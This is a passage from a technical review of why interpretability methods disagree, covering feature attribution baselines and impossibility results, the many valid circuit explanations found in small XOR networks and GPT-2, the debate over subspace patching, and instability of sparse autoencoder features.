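where b′ and c′ are the baseline values. It is 3 for a baseline of zeros and 0 when b already has its actual value. The gap between deletion and Shapley scores thus measures the interaction relative to a baseline, and a researcher who picks an unlucky baseline can miss the interaction entirely.

A method that divides up the output cannot avoid this choice by omitting the baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof. If a function always outputs 5, no input affects it, so every input should score 0. But if the scores had to add up to the output itself, rather than to its difference from some reference, they would have to add up to 5.

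With real data, a poor replacement value can resemble what the model is trained to detect. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, applied deletion to a network that detects flood water in satellite radar images. They varied the size and shape of the deleted patches and the values that replaced them, and some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. Water looks dark on radar, so filling a patch with the lowest value in the image puts something like water there. Random noise caused a similar problem in a test of faithfulness, where the network classified noise-filled regions as water regardless of what they had shown before.

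### Functions that curve

Gradient methods can also disagree with the others when a function has only one input and therefore no interactions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use the function

h(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient × input gives x a score of 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 covers a distance of 2 with an average slope of ½, since the function is rising for half of the way, and gives a score of 1. Deletion and the Shapley value also give 1.

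Sundararajan and colleagues treat the zero gradient as a failure, because x is the only input and the output did change. They are right if the user wants to know why the output differs from its value at the baseline. But zero is correct if the user wants to know how much a slightly larger or smaller x would change the output.

Curvature can separate Shapley values from integrated gradients too, but only when it occurs together with an interaction. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, proved that the two methods agree on sums of smooth single-input functions and on plain products such as 3bc. They disagree on 3bc². At the same example and with a baseline of zeros, 2a + 3bc² gets four different explanations:

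| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Deletion | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The last two rows both divide the correct total. The Shapley value splits the joint term equally because it vanishes if either input is missing. Integrated gradients gives c twice as much as b because the term is twice as sensitive to c everywhere on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, the function min(x₁, x₂). At (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They write that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. No measurement of the function could show which is right, because both methods describe it correctly and differ only in how they share the credit.

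In practice this difference may be modest. Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo trained neural networks on 10,000 simulated examples from an additive function. The two methods agree exactly on the function itself but differed slightly on the trained network, which suggests that the network had learned small interactions absent from the data. The differences were larger for a function with interactions, but too small for them to prefer either method on accuracy. They recommended Baseline Shapley because it also works for models built from decision trees.

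### A common formula

Functional decomposition extends the three-input example to any function. It writes the output as a constant, plus a term for each input alone, plus a term for each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Each term contains only what the smaller groups of inputs cannot account for. With a baseline of zeros, 2a + 3bc already has this form, with one single-input term and one pair term. Many attribution scores then follow the same formula,

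score of i = fᵢ + Σ w_S · f_S,

where the sum runs over every group *S* of two or more inputs that includes *i*. The methods differ in the weight w_S:

| Score | Weight of a joint term | Result for 2a + 3bc |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding the input alone to the baseline | 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Shapley value | 1 / size of the group | (2, 1.5, 1.5) |
| Deletion | 1 | (2, 3, 3) |

If two of these methods treat absent inputs in the same way, their scores differ only by a weighted sum of the joint terms. *GRANITE* states this as a theorem. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) reduces every method that works by removing inputs to three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove an input, and how to weight the results. Its list covers more than twenty published methods, including several that their inventors designed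 by intuition, without reference to game theory.

The remaining source of disagreement within this scheme is correlation between the inputs. Suppose the inputs of g = 2a + 1.5b + 1.5c follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a and b have a correlation of 0.5, and c is independent of both. The example is still (1, 1, 1). Under the interventional notion of absence, which ignores the correlation, all three methods give (2, 1.5, 1.5), as before. Under the conditional notion, which uses it, the scores are:

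| Score | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input alone | 2.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.875 | 1.625 | 1.5 |
| Deletion | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Learning that a = 1 raises the expected value of b from 0 to 0.5, so a gets credit for its own 2 units and for 0.75 units that come from b. Deleting a lowers the output by only 1 unit, because the expected value of a given b is still about 0.5. Input c moves from last place to first, though the function is purely additive. A gap between deletion and Shapley scores is therefore evidence of an interaction in the model only when the scores are interventional, because conditional scores also reflect correlations in the data.

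Estimating absent inputs from data can also produce badly wrong attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. Shapley values based on conditional averages gave those seven nonzero scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten features' scores identical. The noise left no two patients with exactly the same value for any feature, so any one feature was enough to identify a patient, and whichever feature came first in an ordering received all the credit. The true correlations had hardly changed, so the identical scores were an error of the method.

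### Splitting the input space

If interactions and correlations cause the disagreement, it should disappear wherever both are absent. Suppose b can only be 0 or 1 in 2a + 3bc. The function is then 2a + 3c for examples with b = 1 and 2a for those with b = 0. Both are additive, so the methods agree within each group if the baseline also comes from that group.

*GRANITE* searches for such groups automatically. The researcher chooses two kinds of score to reconcile. The algorithm tries splitting the data at up to 40 values of each feature, keeps the split that most reduces the difference between the scores, and repeats this inside each part. This produces a small decision tree whose branches are regions of the input space.

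The main test used hourly rental records from a bike-sharing system, with ten features such as the hour, the temperature and whether it was a working day. The researchers trained boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest, found the regions on training data, and measured the remaining disagreement on new data. The ranges below cover the three models and give the disagreement as a percentage of its level before any split.

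| Scores compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on predictions, with and without interactions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Importance for accuracy, with and without interactions | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Effect on predictions, with and without correlations | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Importance for accuracy, with and without correlations | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

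These percentages alone do not show that the models behave differently in different regions. Measured by squared differences, a smooth product of two evenly spread inputs would shrink to 25%, 6% and 2% over three rounds of halving. The location of the splits is better evidence. One split separated working days, when predicted rentals peaked at rush hour, from other days, when they peaked in the afternoon, so no single hourly curve could describe both.

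In the same data, two measures of importance disagree because some features are correlated. The first, a common one, shuffles a feature's values across the whole dataset and records how much the model's error grows. It ranked "working day" as the second most important feature. The second is a conditional version that shuffles values only among records whose other features are similar, and it gave "working day" no importance. The weekday and holiday features together determine whether a day is a working day, so the conditional shuffling changed almost none of the values. Both results are correct, because the model relies on "working day", but a model trained without it could have recovered the same information from the other two features.

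Within *GRANITE*'s regions, both measures gave "working day" an importance of zero, which is easy to misread because the feature still matters a great deal. The algorithm used it to define the regions, and a feature that is constant within a region always scores zero there. Likewise, b scores 0 in the region b = 1 of the three-input function, although setting it to zero would remove 3 units of output.

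Splitting works less well when effects change gradually. If b can take any value between 0 and 1, no finite number of splits removes the interaction 3bc completely. A simulated robot arm with eight joint angles needed eight regions, which would leave a user with 64 curves to read. Allowing pairs of angles in the explanation reduced the number of regions to four, but in two of them the scores for one pair still disagreed strongly.

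A simpler remedy is to score inputs in groups. If b and c form one group, deleting both lowers the output by 3 units, the group's Shapley value is 3, and their integrated gradients add up to 3. All three methods then give 2 to a and 3 to the pair. The only information lost is how the 3 units divide between b and c, which the function does not determine. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a similar case for grouping, proving that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features.

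### The impossibility theorem

The functions f and g had the same Shapley values but behaved differently when b was removed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs exist for almost any behaviour a user might want to check. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whether the baseline is a single input or a whole dataset. When a model is a sum of single-input functions, a linear method gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone.

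A single input shows how the proof works. Suppose two loan models score applicants by income, on a scale where the applicant is at 1 and the baseline is at 0:

model A: |x − ½|  model B: 1 − |x − ½|.

Both models output ½ at the baseline and ½ for the applicant, so every complete method must give income an attribution of 0 in both. Yet a small increase in income would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. With several inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, but linearity extends the argument to each input separately.

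The general result needs two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight on values outside the range the user is asking about, as the baseline of 0 does here. The class of possible models must also contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the example and vary freely further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Then, for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both.

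It follows that a user who sees only the scores cannot reliably distinguish two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. For any decision rule based on the scores,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports its absence, both for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1. The theorem therefore rules out two common inferences: that a positive score means raising the input will raise the output, and that a score of zero means the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

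A worst-case result doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces such models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether the scores could predict which way the output would change, or whether it would be especially sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images every method was close to chance, but the features were single pixels, which are very small units for such a test.

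Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. Their own theorem is again about disagreement between models rather than methods, in this case models retrained on correlated features. If income and debt ratio carry much the same information, some training runs will rely more on one and some on the other. A ranking of the two features must then change from run to run, be wrong about some of the models, or declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

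Some narrower questions can still be answered despite the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. For very small changes to the input, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient distinguishes sensitive from insensitive features without error. In the income example, the gradient at the applicant is +1 for model A and −1 for model B.

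For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. This works if there is a limit to how fast the output can change, because any sizeable effect then covers a range of inputs that random sampling will eventually hit. In one example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of sensitive models and raise no false alarms. Often the user needs far fewer runs. An applicant who wants to know what a particular raise would do needs only two, one with the current income and one with the higher income.

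## A small XOR network: thousands of explanations that pass the same tests

The three-input function had no internal steps, so the methods could only disagree about how to share credit among its inputs. A trained network does have internal steps, so two explanations can agree on every output but disagree about how the network computes it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this with XOR ("exclusive or"), a function of two inputs A and B that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They trained very small networks to compute XOR, then asked which simpler operations, such as AND and OR, each network combines and which neurons carry them out.

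The networks were small enough for the researchers to list candidate explanations and test each one, whereas studies of larger models rely on searches that may miss valid candidates. The researchers also kept the question and the tests fixed. If two conflicting explanations pass the same exact test, the conflict can't come from sampling error or a difference in target quantity, so the remaining cause is non-uniqueness.

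### Finding a circuit and then interpreting it

The main XOR networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. One way to explain such a network is to look first for a circuit, a subset of its neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. The researcher deletes everything else and measures

circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give the same output.

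A circuit with an error of zero is called perfect. The researcher then interprets it by assigning each neuron a logic gate and a threshold that converts the neuron's activation into 0 or 1. The assignment is a consistent mapping if applying a neuron's gate to the converted activations of the neurons that feed into it always gives the same result as converting the neuron's own activation.

One neuron illustrates how several explanations can pass this test. Its activation was highest when both inputs were 0, lower when one of them was 1, and lowest when both were 1. With a threshold of 0.321, the activation counts as 1 only for the input (0, 0), so the neuron computes "neither A nor B". With a threshold of −0.003, it counts as 1 for every input except (1, 1), so the neuron computes "not both A and B". A second neuron in the same layer allowed the same two readings, so the two could swap roles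 and the circuit would still compute XOR. In total, the circuit had 24 valid readings.

### Proposing an algorithm and then locating it

The other strategy starts from an algorithm, for example

P = A or B
Q = not (A and B)
output = P and Q,

and searches for neurons that hold P and Q. The test is an interchange intervention, which transfers an intermediate value from one run to another. In the network that contained the circuit above, the third neuron of the first hidden layer was a candidate for P. One interchange works as follows:

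1. Run the algorithm and the network on a source input, (1, 1). In the algorithm P = 1. In the network, record the activation of the third neuron.
2. Run both on a base input, (0, 0), but insert the recorded values. P becomes 1 instead of 0, and the third neuron takes its activation from the source run.
3. Compare the outputs. Q keeps its value from the base input, which is 1 because A and B are not both 1. The algorithm therefore outputs 1, and the network must do the same.

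This is a demanding prediction, because XOR is 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). An explanation that only matched the network's ordinary outputs would give no reason to expect a 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all base and source pairs for which the two outputs match:

accuracy = matching pairs / all pairs.

Two binary inputs have four possible combinations, which give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. A mapping is perfect if its accuracy is 1 for every intermediate variable. The mapping with P on the third neuron was perfect, but so was one with P on the first.

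### The counts

The table gives results for two networks of the same shape, both trained on XOR. The examples above use the second network.

| | Main example | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Valid readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 | 1,936 |
| Valid readings in total | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Candidate algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms with a perfect mapping | 2 | 4 |
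| Perfect mappings in total | 159 | 12 |

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Under this broad definition, some nearly identical explanations are incompatible. In the second network, for example, "not (A and B), and (A or B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))" both passed on the same neurons. By the rules of logic, these are the same computation with 0 and 1 exchanged at the intermediate steps.

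Merging such pairs would reduce the totals but still leave more than one explanation. The circuit in which two neurons can swap roles would still have more than one interpretation, and P would still have two possible locations. The circuit search also missed some candidates because it did not cover gates spread over several neurons.

### Spare capacity and the complexity claim

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks, each trained on a single logic gate, and varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five. The median number of valid circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

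In a second experiment, they kept three neurons per layer and trained each network to compute between one and six gates at once. The number of valid explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but the changes beyond four were not statistically significant.

These results only partly support the suggestion by Krishna and colleagues that disagreement grows with model complexity. The first experiment fits the suggestion if complexity means the number of neurons, but the second is evidence against it if complexity means how much the network has to compute. Spare capacity explains both results better. A large network with an easy task has many parts that could do it, whereas a small network with several tasks has fewer neurons to spare.

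When many explanations are valid, two methods can easily find different ones, even if the task is as simple as XOR. Their disagreement would then be poor evidence that the model is doing something complicated. Two methods could still pick the same explanation out of thousands, so the number of valid explanations doesn't measure disagreement. Part of the growth in that number also comes from larger networks having more subsets to test.

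Better training did not solve the problem. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of valid algorithms but not the number of places where each one fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the average total of valid readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000. The researchers even found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate.

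They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its final block, with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, each of these can complete it, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits. So the problem is not limited to logic gates, though the block they searched was no larger than the XOR networks.

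### The dispute over subspace patching

The XOR test replaced the activations of individual neurons. In a language model, a concept is often spread over many neurons, so researchers may transfer only the part of an activation that lies along one direction *v* of length 1:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v.

This is called subspace patching. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction where the transfer has the effect a proposed algorithm predicts.

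Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* through three hidden units:

x → h = (x, 0, x) → output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third unit seems to carry the signal from input to output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third unit changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5.

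Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden state to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the patch carried that difference into the second unit, which is never active in an ordinary run. This patch is as successful as the one on the third unit when judged only by its effect on the output.

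They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They searched for a direction that represents which name came first, both in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, that each patch removed. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

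| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the MLP layer depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Replacing the layer's entire activation even slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks, so Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching in general.

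Méloux and colleagues summarise *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) as a pragmatic argument that the explanations are still useful for prediction and control. Wu and colleagues do judge an explanation by how well it lets researchers control the model through interventions, but their main objections are more specific.

In the copying network, the third unit's direction would also count as an illusion under the check for disconnected parts, even though everyone accepts that direction. It is (0, 0, 1), the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

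Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components often contribute to one answer and three shifts of this size would change it.

The deeper objection is that the copying network has more than one correct description. If the hidden coordinates are rotated, the network computes x − x + x, and the supposedly illusory direction supplies one of the positive terms. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network and admit that a "true" mechanistic explanation is hard to define. They reply that in GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, which seem to do different kinds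 of work.

Part of this dispute is about what each method is meant to measure. Patching along the combined direction correctly shows that changing the activation in this way changes the output, but not that the model relies on that route when it processes ordinary text. The first result may be enough for an engineer who only wants to change the output.

Makelov and colleagues have the better argument about what the MLP layer learned. They replaced the layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore little evidence about the original weights, however well the direction controls the output.

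### Is one explanation necessary?

Explanatory pluralism is the view in the philosophy of science that one phenomenon can have several legitimate explanations, because they serve different purposes or simplify it in different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) supports this view for neural networks by defining an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, so changing the level produces a different interpretation.

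The level of detail can also change what an explanation is useful for. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components stayed similar across inputs but barely differed between tasks, while circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but also varied from input to input.

This kind of pluralism does not resolve the XOR case, where Méloux and colleagues fixed both the purpose and the level of description. They compare the case to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. The comparison holds for explanations that no further experiment could tell apart. The circuit readings had passed a weaker test, which never changed a value inside a circuit, so some of them may fail when a researcher changes those values.

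The type of control matters, even on the more pragmatic view that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts and controls the model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, rather than facts about particular capitals, so disrupting an answer by zeroing them did not reveal what information they carried.

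### Stricter tests

Choosing the smallest circuit does not always give a unique explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs "A or B". Either node alone reproduces the output, so there are two circuits of the same size, each with one node.

Interventions on single nodes can distinguish these circuits. If A is set to 0 while X is 1, B keeps the full network's output at 1, but the circuit containing only A predicts 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit containing only B in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result, so the stricter test identifies a single circuit.

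Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. But their interchange test already intervenes on the network, and several algorithms and locations still passed it. More interventions can rule out rival explanations, but they don't guarantee that only one will remain.

Researchers also need to limit which translations they permit between activations and algorithm steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily complex translations can match any network to any algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which makes the test informative but relies on the same approximation as linear probes and sparse autoencoders. This restriction is reasonable for now, because *How Causal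 Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a pretrained large language model using a causal variable with a non-linear representation, though there are examples in small networks trained on special tasks.

Joshi and colleagues propose the more modest goal of reporting the whole set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. In the second XOR network, for example, all four algorithms that passed use the AND and the OR of the inputs, or their negations, as intermediate steps. A researcher could report those shared steps with more confidence than any particular choice of neurons.

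### Do the results carry over to language models?

A large language model has far more capacity than a layer of three neurons, but it also performs far more tasks. In the XOR experiments, these two factors had opposite effects on the number of explanations, so we can't predict from those results how many a large model will have.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification, with a penalty for reusing connections from a circuit they had already found. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each ranked the correct name higher in 100% of cases. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Chen and colleagues argue that such alternatives become more common as models get deeper and wider.

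The result shows that several circuits can each be sufficient for the task, but not that the intact model uses all of them. Each circuit was tested with every other connection set to zero, a state the model never enters on its own. Deleting either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though most of the other circuit was still in place. So a circuit that works in isolation can fail to perform the task inside the rest of the model, much as a dormant pathway can work only under a special intervention.

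Circuits that look different may also perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the input tokens were. The circuits differed, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

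The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained six small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different components. The tests found this difference, so the copying result is unlikely to come from insensitive tests. However, the method could have missed differences in token positions or in features within a component.

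*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Mahale extracted circuits for indirect object identification from GPT-2 Small using thousands of combinations of published settings, and turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. The circuits' behaviour also agreed barely more than expected by chance (0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they were not different forms of one mechanism.

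Makou and colleagues kept the extraction method fixed, while Mahale changed the measure of success, the form of ablation and other settings. Many of those changes alter the quantity being estimated, so the 73.2% reflects differences in the question as well as non-uniqueness. It also counts differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements disagreed about the layers in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits carry some information about the model, but a regulator could still receive contradictory accounts from two competent analysts.

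Yavuz's second experiment suggests that the model's confidence is another influence. It used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. The correct answer is Scar, but inserting the activations that 12 neurons had on a question about the main character could change the answer to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in three small language models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone.

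This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a weak preference for the correct answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where the preference was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. A simple explanation is that when the model is close to changing its answer, many small interventions are enough to change it. The number of valid explanations then depends partly on the chosen input, even though the model stays the same.

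## Sparse dictionaries: different features from the same activations

The XOR networks had thousands of valid circuits, and a similar problem arises with the feature dictionaries that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. Researchers can train two SAEs on the same activations, varying only the random starting weights or the number of features, and compare the dictionaries. If SAEs find the model's own basic units, the two should largely agree.

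### Why the training objective allows several dictionaries

Besides reconstruction error, the original SAE objective penalises the total strength of the active features. The popular TopK version drops this penalty and minimises only the reconstruction error,

‖h − Dz‖², with at most *k* of the strengths z₁, …, z_m above zero.

Neither version takes into account what the model does with the activation afterwards.

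Suppose each of a model's activations is a pair of numbers. Algebra passages produce (3, 1) and geometry passages produce (3, −1). Dictionary directions have length 1, and feature strengths cannot be negative. If the dictionary has room for one feature, the best direction is (1, 0). The feature is active with strength 3 on both kinds of passage and reconstructs both as (3, 0), with a squared error of 1 each. Someone who looked at those passages would label the feature "mathematics".

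If the dictionary has two features but only one can be active at a time (*k* = 1), the best directions are (3, 1)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10, which reconstruct both kinds of passage perfectly. An "algebra" feature and a "geometry" feature replace the mathematics feature. Researchers call this feature splitting.

If two features can be active at once (*k* = 2), the solution is no longer unique. The directions (1, 3)/√10 and (1, −3)/√10 also give a perfect reconstruction, for example

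(3, 1) = 5.27 × (1, 3)/√10 + 4.22 × (1, −3)/√10.

| Dictionary | Strengths on algebra | Strengths on geometry | Total strength | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10 | 3.16 and 0 | 0 and 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 |
| (1, 3)/√10 and (1, −3)/√10 | 5.27 and 4.22 | 4.22 and 5.27 | 9.49 | 0 |

Infinitely many other pairs work equally well, so a TopK SAE could learn any of them, depending on its starting weights. A penalty on total strength would select the first dictionary. The total is always at least the length of the activation, 3.16, and equals it only when a single feature points exactly along the activation. The penalty would select this dictionary whether or not the model treats algebra and geometry as separate concepts.

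*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an SAE trained on a full dataset and one trained on a random part of it converge to the same features if they share an objective, the data is plentiful, training finds the best solution, and all the best solutions use the same features. The example with *k* = 2 violates the last condition. Concepts that always occur together also violate it, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. The third condition is also doubtful in practice, because training can stop at one of the loss's many local optima.

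### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers usually compare dictionaries by measuring the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They commonly count two features as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7. In the example, the mathematics direction has a similarity of 0.95 with each narrow direction, so both count as versions of it. The two dictionaries in the table have no matches, since the highest similarity between their directions is 0.6.

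*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared GPT-2 Small SAEs ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no match in the SAE with 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding unmatched features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had missed some information altogether. Adding matched features tended to worsen it, because the smaller SAE already captured much of the same information.

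Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. In a dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, a blue square activates both "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only "blue square". The second description is sparser, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

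To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a large one. It broke the direction for "Einstein" into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and several other things. The decompositions accounted for only 55% of the variance in the large SAE's directions, but they suggest that many features of large SAEs are not basic units.

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs of different sizes offer different levels of detail, and that users should choose the size that suits their task. This fits the algebra example well, because a passage can be about both mathematics and algebra, so the two labels do not conflict.

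However, a larger dictionary doesn't always draw meaningful distinctions. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide a concept along an arbitrary boundary. For example, each might respond to its own random-looking selection of mathematical terms. Both features seem sensible when inspected alone, and the problem appears only when someone compares them.

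### Dictionaries of the same size

If SAEs' features differed only in level of detail, SAEs of the same size, trained the same way on the same data, should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which is its entry in the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one in the way that maximised average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

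Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

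Other studies report more agreement, partly because they measure it differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This is the average correlation between matched features, not the share of features that matched.

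The settings also matter, as the two-number example would predict. Allowing more features to be active at once gives the SAE more ways to build the same activation. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable with *k* = 64, 56% with *k* = 128 and almost none with *k* = 256. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same trend over a smaller range. When they used the original penalty on total strength, only 0.3% of features were unstable, though the SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity). This stability does not show that the features are closer to the model's own units, since the penalty can favour combined features such as "blue square".

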